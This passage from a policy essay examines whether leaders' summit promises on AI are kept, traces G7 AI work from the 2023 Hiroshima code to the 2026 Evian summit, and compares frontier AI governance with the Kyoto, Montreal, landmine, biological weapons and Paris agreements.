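UN climate conferences are another possible comparison. More than 100 leaders went to Copenhagen in 2009, many of them for the final days, and the conference only "took note" of a political accord that a smaller group had negotiated. In Paris in 2015, about 150 leaders came for the opening and then left ministers and officials to finish a treaty. The two meetings suggest that leaders may be more useful for giving instructions than for drafting. But Paris also had six more years of preparation, and the United States and China had reached an understanding on climate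 beforehand.

None of these studies or comparisons isolates the effect of rank. The best-supported conclusion is that, among governments represented by their leaders, what happens in ministries afterwards seems to make a large difference to whether promises are kept.

### Promises that attach to a leader

Political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith offer a theory of why a leader's own promise might matter. In *Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments* (2000), they suppose that other countries punish the leader who broke a promise, and resume cooperation once that leader leaves office.

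Suppose that foreign cooperation is worth 10 units a year to a country's citizens. Their leader breaks a promise with three years left in office, and foreign partners refuse to cooperate until she leaves. The citizens would lose 30 units by keeping her. If voters would lose only 5 by replacing her, they have a reason to do so, and a leader who expects that has a reason to keep her word. Citizens who would lose 100 units by removing a dictator are better off keeping him, so the threat of lost cooperation does little to restrain him.

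The theory predicts that promises are more credible when voters can easily remove the leader who made them. It also predicts that a change of leader resets relations. That would help explain why Washington and Beijing presented their AI talks as new in 2026, but not why the talks had already stalled under Biden.

However, the theory is about who governs a country, so it offers little guidance on who should attend a summit. If a technology minister makes a promise with the prime minister's approval and the government breaks it, other countries can still blame the prime minister. A leader's signature may make that responsibility more visible, but the theory applies without one.

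The Toronto grades are a poor test of whether promises lapse when the leaders who made them leave office, because graders usually stop after about a year, when most of those leaders are still in power. Many AI promises, such as building up a testing institute or agreeing on common standards, would take longer than that to keep.

Leaders might also fear punishment at home. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), using a survey of Americans. Some read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about one who threatened to intervene and then backed down. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who backed down, although the military outcome was the same.

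Voters can remember a threat of war more easily than a promise to share test results. Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) examined a case closer to summit promises, in which a president breaks an international trade agreement. The breach mattered mainly to people without strong opinions about trade, while those who already favoured or opposed trade barriers cared more about the policy itself. A leader who breaks a promise on AI to help national companies might therefore lose little support from voters who already wanted those companies helped.

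Researchers in these experiments also tell participants that the president has broken his word, which voters could seldom work out from a vague summit text.

### The objection that the promises are easy

High compliance may mean that governments promised very little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can easily comply with a shallow agreement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expect deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement, because governments have more to gain by cheating on them.

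Suppose three governments would each have trained 100 AI inspectors without a summit.

| Promise | Inspectors trained | Share of promise delivered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 100% | 20 |
| 200 | 150 | 75% | 50 |

The government that kept the smallest share of its promise achieved the most. In *Performance Measurement under Rational International Overpromising Regimes* (2008), von Furstenberg later argued that such shortfalls can be routine, with governments regularly promising somewhat more than anyone expects them to deliver. He considers this productive up to a point. If everyone expected 150 inspectors from the start, grading against the promised 200 would make an ordinary result look like a failure.

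The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes explain broken agreements differently from Downs and his colleagues. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that states usually break agreements because the wording is ambiguous, they lack capacity or change takes time. They thought deliberate cheating was less common, so clearer rules and practical help may work better than penalties. Kokotsis's comparison of well-funded finance ministries with weaker environment ministries fits this explanation.

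The Toronto group instead replies that harder promises sometimes get better results. Its quick test of ambition is the verb, so a promise to "implement" or "build" counts as ambitious and one to "continue" or "sustain" does not. At the 1996 summit in Lyon, members scored 78 per cent on ambitious promises and 60 per cent on the rest. For 2025, the Global Governance Program's scores by December were 78 per cent on ambitious promises and about 70 per cent on the others, a gap of about 8 points. It reports the second figure as 35 per cent because it halves the score of unambitious promises in this calculation.

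*Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?* (Burton 2016), an earlier study from the same group, found the opposite. For 108 promises made from 2010 to 2015, it reports a strong negative correlation (−0.78) between ambition and compliance. Burton measured ambition by whether a promise named a policy, a result or both. Her clearest examples were the 2015 summit, with the lowest ambition and a compliance score of +0.68, and the 2010 summit, with the highest ambition and a score of +0.46. In Kirton's later table, compliance for those two summits differs by only 2 percentage points, so this finding is also less secure than it looks.

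Neither measure captures depth as Downs and his colleagues define it. A government may promise to "implement" something it was about to do anyway, while a promise to "continue" paying for foreign aid could be hard to keep during budget cuts. The 2025 promise to enhance border management counts as ambitious because of its verb, and all eight members scored 100 per cent on it, but several of those governments were under heavy pressure from voters to do it.

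Given this objection, a compliance score should not be read as a measure of what a summit achieved. The objection does not show that every kept promise was empty, and the early comparison with economic forecasts suggests that some were not. For AI, it is mainly a reason not to extrapolate from easy promises to demanding ones. Governments that reliably support AI adoption by small businesses might behave very differently if a promise required them to delay a profitable model.

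### From the Hiroshima code to the Evian summit

The G7's first major work on advanced AI began at its summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. The leaders asked their ministers to set up a working group, in cooperation with the OECD, to discuss generative AI by the end of 2023.

They met the deadline. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, the leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven points include testing models for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft, and helping users identify AI-generated content. The code has no penalties and, unlike the Seoul commitments of the following year, no thresholds at which a company must stop.

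Governments then added a way to follow up. The OECD designed a questionnaire based on the code, tried it out with companies in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. Developers describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies were among the twenty organisations that reported in the first round that spring, but Meta and xAI did not take part.

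The questionnaire gives outsiders comparable answers from different companies, which would have been hard to obtain without a joint request. Its effect on safety is less certain, because a company can answer every question by describing what it already does. Leaders' authority may have helped start the work, but ministers, officials and the OECD completed it, a sequence similar to that of the International AI Safety Report.

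Two years after Hiroshima, the G7 had shifted its emphasis from managing AI's risks towards adopting it. At Kananaskis in 2025, leaders issued an AI Adoption Roadmap, published by the Prime Minister of Canada. It presents AI as a way to "unlock competitiveness" and contains plans for smaller businesses. Scott counts a record 70 promises on digital subjects, including AI and quantum technology, at that summit, about two thirds of them on AI.

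The 2026 G7 summit took place in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On 12 June the American commerce secretary had put export controls on Anthropic's leading models. The company had found that its newest model, Mythos, could overcome some of the best cyber defences. Macron invited the heads of major AI companies to the final session, and all the G7 leaders took part.

According to Kirton, the leaders discussed AI vigorously in private but made no promises about AI in general. They also did not reaffirm the 70 promises from the previous year. He attributes the lack of new promises partly to the American government, which was still deciding its position on common regulation. Macron had also designed the summit to keep Trump in the room and the group united, which favoured subjects Trump would agree on.

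At Evian, the G7 leaders made ten promises on protecting children online, which the leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported. Macron had put that subject on the agenda months earlier. Discussion of frontier AI continued at his November meeting in Paris, where nine governments signed a text and the United States did not. The Toronto group can grade the promises on children's safety before the United States hosts the G7 in 2027, but the leaders made no promise on frontier AI at Evian for it to grade.

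## When major powers stay out: climate, landmines, ozone and biological weapons

Governments that do not want to wait for a major power to accept rules on frontier AI could make an agreement without it. Governments have done this for greenhouse gases and landmines. They gave up on an agreement on biological weapons when the United States refused, and they made it expensive to stay out of the agreement on the ozone layer.

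### Why agreements tend to be small or shallow

There is no world government to force a state to join a treaty or remain in one. The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore studied agreements that hold without outside enforcement because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He concluded that such agreements achieve little when many states share the problem.

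Suppose ten states face a common danger. If a state acts against it, that state gives up 10 units and every state, including that one, gains 3. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 7, so none does.

| States acting | Net gain of each member | What a member would get by leaving | Total gain for all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0, because the other two stop | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, because the other three stop | 80 |
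| 5 | 5 | 12, because the other four continue | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 27, because the other nine continue | 200 |

In a model with ten states, each state that acts bears a cost of 10 and gives all ten a benefit of 3. Three states acting together would each receive 9, which is less than the cost, but four would each receive 12. An agreement among four holds because each member knows that leaving would end it. With five members, one that leaves saves 10 and loses only 3, because the other four still have a reason to continue. The agreement therefore settles at four members and produces a total net benefit of 80 out of a possible 200, with each member gaining 2 and each of the six outsiders gaining 12.

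Every state might join an agreement if there is little to gain from it. If each action were worth 1.1 instead of 3, all ten states would have to act before any of them benefited, and each would then gain just 1. Nobody would leave, because one departure would end the agreement.

Now suppose one of the ten states causes most of the danger. Its action is worth 21 to every state, and the action of each of the other nine is worth 1. If the large state refuses, each of the others would have to give up 10 to act and would gain only 9 even if all nine acted, so they do nothing. If each had to give up only 3, a group of four could form, but every state would gain only 4, compared with 30 if all ten acted. The refusal removes 70 per cent of the benefit directly, and it may also remove the others' reason to act.

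Real governments can change these sums with trade penalties, payments and criticism.

### Kyoto: a treaty that went ahead without the United States

Under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012. Vice President Al Gore flew to Kyoto and told the American negotiators to be more flexible, and the United States signed the following year. But the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. President Bill Clinton never asked it to approve the protocol, and in 2001 President George W. Bush said he would not ratify. Sending someone of Gore's rank may have helped negotiators agree on a text, but it did not win the Senate support needed for ratification.

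The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for about 17 per cent. Once the United States refused to ratify, Russia's ratification became essential, because the other industrialised countries together accounted for only about 47 per cent. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

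Canada and Japan also used their new bargaining power. Before they would ratify, they demanded generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). The treaty survived the loss of its largest member partly because it required less of the remaining members.

The table uses Barrett's figures to compare some countries' targets with their emissions by 2005. Both columns show the change from the base year, usually 1990, and exclude land use.

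| Country | Target | Change by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −14.8% |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% |
| United States (did not ratify) | −7% | +16.3% |

Emissions had grown faster in Canada, which had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, than in the United States, which had not. Russia's emissions were far below its limit because it had received more emission rights than it needed, so it could comply without new policies and sell the surplus. Canada withdrew from the protocol in 2012.

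The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing an emissions target was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous target for that period before agreeing to take part. Barrett contrasts this "self-inflicted" punishment with a trade dispute. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on products such as Florida's citrus fruit, timed for the year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

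American absence was only one of Kyoto's problems. Barrett argues that global emissions would have kept rising even if every country had joined and complied, because developing countries had no limits and industrialised countries' cuts were small and lasted five years.

### Montreal: trade limits and money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans parties from trading these chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat of a ban was credible because imposing it would also protect a party's own industry from foreign producers who had accepted no limits. According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose it.

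In the ten-state example, a member of the full group gets 20 and could get 27 by leaving. If the other nine respond with a trade penalty of 8, a state that leaves gets only 19, so no member gains by leaving. This assumes the nine are willing to impose the penalty.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added a fund through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007, donors had contributed $2.27 billion. Barrett cites an estimate that the protocol had by then also reduced greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto was meant to, because many chemicals that damage ozone also warm the planet.

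The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had unusually good conditions. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were the best placed to sell the substitutes. The United States was also a member from the beginning. The protocol is therefore good evidence of how major powers can bring other states into an agreement, but it does not show that other states could have brought in the United States.

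### Biological weapons: six years of talks, ended by one government

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but sets up no inspection body. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built a very large weapons programme. From 1995, the parties worked by consensus on a protocol that would require governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them.

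In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. He argued that inspectors would fail to catch a determined cheat, because legal and illegal work use much the same equipment, and that their visits would expose American biodefence research and companies' trade secrets. The talks stopped, and at a review conference that December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The conference then adjourned for a year. The convention still has no verification system.

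Mahley was an ambassador, and his statement was enough to end more than six years of work. As in the autonomous weapons talks, the rank of the person delivering the refusal did not change its effect.

The other governments could in theory have adopted the protocol without the United States, but they chose not to. They would have opened their own companies to inspection while the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, kept its companies closed. It is hard to judge whether this was a mistake. The protocol might have become another Kyoto, but it would have given inspectors years of practice and later American governments something to join.

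### Landmines: a norm that reached some outsiders

Governments that wanted to ban antipersonnel mines left the consensus forum in Geneva and wrote the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. It entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 other states had done so by 2025, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that treaties can change how states behave even when major powers don't join. E-International Relations' *Review* describes the book as a challenge to scholars who assume that great powers wholly determine whether global rules succeed. Bower's two cases are the Mine Ban Treaty and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. He argues that power includes the ability to shape how others think about the world, and that states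 gain standing by being seen to respect the law. A treaty can therefore affect a state outside it if that state wants to be seen as responsible or if its allies have joined.

American policy offers some support for this. In 2014 President Barack Obama gave up using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, which brought American policy close to the treaty's rules, although the country did not join. President Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020 and President Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Then, in November 2024, Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. The norm may have influenced American policy, but it did not hold once American leaders thought the mines were needed. The treaty also doesn't explain everything that outsiders did, since the United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

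Russia's use of mines in Ukraine also led members to leave the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had then destroyed about a million mines, so the norm was once strong enough that a country with a long Russian border gave up its mines. Russia's absence from the treaty mattered little to these countries while they felt safe, but after 2022 their governments concluded that it put them at a disadvantage.

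The publisher's description of *Norms Without the Great Powers* acknowledges that critics have called treaties of this kind utopian and counterproductive. A narrower objection seems stronger. Mines are cheap and many armies used them, so every state that gave them up removed real weapons from the world. But if only a few states can build a technology, the others give up nothing by renouncing it, and the states that have it would carry on.

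Bower's argument can partly hold despite this objection, because many states buy and use technologies that few can make. A hundred governments that refuse to buy a product may influence its maker, but only if the maker needs their business. Their influence therefore depends on market power as much as on norms.

### Whether one country's exit weakens the others

The United States has twice left the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own emissions target and must report on it. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on the day after the 2020 presidential election (Time), and Biden reversed it within months. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, the date The Japan Times (2025) had given a year earlier.

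Sælen, Hovi and colleagues (2020), in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, simulated the effects of a withdrawal with a computer model of 162 actors, counting the European Union as one. In the model, each government responds to what the others promise and deliver. With a reciprocity value of 0.5, a government that sees the others' efforts fall by 2 percentage points reduces its own by 1. The others then react to that reduction, so the first loss spreads. In the simulations, an American withdrawal at first mainly affects American emissions but eventually has a larger effect on everyone else's.

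That result depends heavily on the reciprocity value, which nobody can observe directly. Sælen and colleagues tried different values but excluded negative ones, under which governments would work harder to make up for a country that left. With a value of zero, the American exit would not change other countries' efforts.

Surveys suggest that voters, at least, react weakly to a major power's exit from an agreement, which seems to persuade mainly the supporters of the leader who orders it. *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes experiments that Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate ran in the United States and Argentina. News of the American exit had no meaningful effect on Argentine support for the Paris Agreement, but Argentines who read that their own government might leave became less supportive. Among Republicans surveyed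 a second time, support fell by 9.3 percentage points after Trump's announcement in January 2025.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed about 3,000 people in each of China and the United States, and told some respondents that other countries were burning more coal. Chinese preferences hardly changed. In the largest effect they describe, news that Britain was burning more coal lowered the probability of support for the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but support stayed above 75 per cent. However, respondents in both countries preferred agreements that included the large emitters.

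A less reassuring study, *They reduce, we reduce* (Tam, Ohnuma and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 4,000 people and found more support for climate policies at home among those who thought other countries were making a greater effort. This is a correlation, and people who like climate policy may judge other countries' efforts more generously. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) examined opinion in 26 countries and found little public enthusiasm for matching other countries' behaviour.

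Governments' records since the second withdrawal are mixed. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the combined increase in countries where emissions grew, according to *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which reports on a United Nations study. Every other large economy in the G20 cut its emissions or slowed their growth. That does not look like a general retreat, but one year is a short test because power stations and factories last for decades.

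Climate targets look worse. In October 2025, more than 100 countries had still not submitted the new plans that the Paris Agreement requires, while Trump was pressing other countries, with threats as well as appeals, to abandon climate policy (Schonhardt 2025, *100 countries stall on climate targets ahead of COP30*). E&E News' *Climate targets sputter in most countries* adds that none of the roughly 40 countries tracked by one monitoring project had strengthened its 2030 target. But the slowdown began before Trump returned to office. A United Nations report of November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, already described "stagnation" in countries' ambition.

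The annual climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political decision. It was the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The United States sent nobody, but it had also sent nobody to the previous year's conference, which did reach a decision. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* attributes the failure to a dispute over whether the text should mention phasing out fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for a campaign group in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting that it should.

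An American delegation might have made agreement harder still, because its government promotes coal and oil. Sælen and colleagues cite the researcher Luke Kemp's suggestion that a reluctant United States could do less harm outside the Paris Agreement than inside it. Russia caused this kind of harm by taking part in the autonomous weapons talks, where it did the most to weaken the text.

Overall, the evidence does not support the fear that one country's exit leads a series of others to leave. It is better established that when a large emitter leaves, its emissions are no longer covered by any pledge, and other countries have so far not made up the difference.

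### Which precedent frontier AI resembles

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, a far greater concentration than that of emissions under Kyoto. Most leading developers are also in those two countries. The supply of chips is spread across more countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and only a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

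| Precedent | What frontier AI has in common with it | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Governments fear that restraint will help competitors abroad | A handful of companies would have to change, not whole economies |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Willing states can write a standard without the major powers | Most of those states could not build a frontier model anyway |
| Montreal Protocol | A few producers sell to the whole world and depend on shared suppliers | Producers have no safer substitute ready to sell, and the largest producer's government opposes joint rules |
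| Biological weapons protocol | Inspectors would need access to company secrets, and safe and dangerous work look alike | The largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide |

The biological weapons protocol is probably the closest precedent for the gravest AI risks. A single developer outside an agreement could release a dangerous model and undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, whereas each tonne of carbon a country does not emit helps a little whatever others do. The American objections of 2001, that inspections would put trade secrets at risk and miss the real cheats, would also apply to AI with few changes.

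Countries can address other risks with much less international participation. A country that wants to protect children from harmful chatbots can regulate the products sold to its own citizens, whether or not the United States or China agrees. Landmines are a closer comparison for military AI that many armies can buy.

### Ways to start without a major power

A treaty could set an entry threshold based on computing power instead of emissions. The rough shares above show what different thresholds would mean.

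| Parties must hold at least | Whose participation is indispensable |
|---|---|
| 20% of computing power | Either the United States or China |
| 50% | The United States |
| 90% | Both |

A high threshold for entry into force protects members from bearing a treaty's burdens while the main developers stay out, but it gives those developers' governments a veto. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a low threshold and can enter into force without either of those governments. Kyoto also shows that when the willing states can barely meet a threshold, the last country they need can demand concessions for joining.

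Negotiators could split the duties into two stages. Easier ones, such as reporting incidents, would apply as soon as a few states ratified, and more demanding ones, such as limits on training, only after the major developers' governments had joined. The second stage would reassure members but would probably not attract the absent powers. Barrett recalls that the European Union offered in 2007 to raise its planned emissions cut from 20 to 30 per cent if other rich countries did the same. Those countries had rejected similar offers in the 1990s. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran experiments in ten high-emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges raised support for ambitious policy abroad.

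Market access is a stronger tool. The EU's AI Act already applies to companies that sell models in Europe, wherever they are based. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country's oversight of AI met a common standard. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods had been produced with the help of AI, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

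The Montreal negotiators considered a similar ban on goods made with, but not containing, ozone-destroying chemicals, and dropped it because experts found it impracticable. Such a ban would be even harder to apply to AI, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas but cannot tell from a shirt whether the factory used a language model to plan its production. A rule about AI products is easier to enforce, but it doesn't cover models that a developer uses only inside the company.

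The threat must also be credible. Barrett points out that a trade penalty usually becomes less credible as it becomes more severe, and that an unfair one may start a trade war. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle withhold machines, memory or chips from American companies. But all three rely on the United States for their security, and their own companies would lose their best customers. They are much more likely to join American restrictions on China than to impose any on the United States.

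Members could instead offer outsiders a benefit for joining, as the Montreal fund did. One such benefit could be shared warnings about incidents, but withholding them from outsiders could also hurt members, since an attack could spread to them from an unwarned country. Test results, technical help and access to computing power are easier to reserve for members. These would appeal to countries that lack them, but hardly at all to the United States, which has more of them than any other country.

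For the climate, Barrett advised negotiating separate agreements, each with the enforcement that suits it, instead of one treaty that covers everything. For AI, willing governments could begin by requiring companies to report incidents on those governments' territory. A company based in California would then have to report an attack on a Dutch hospital to the Dutch authorities, even if the United States signed nothing.
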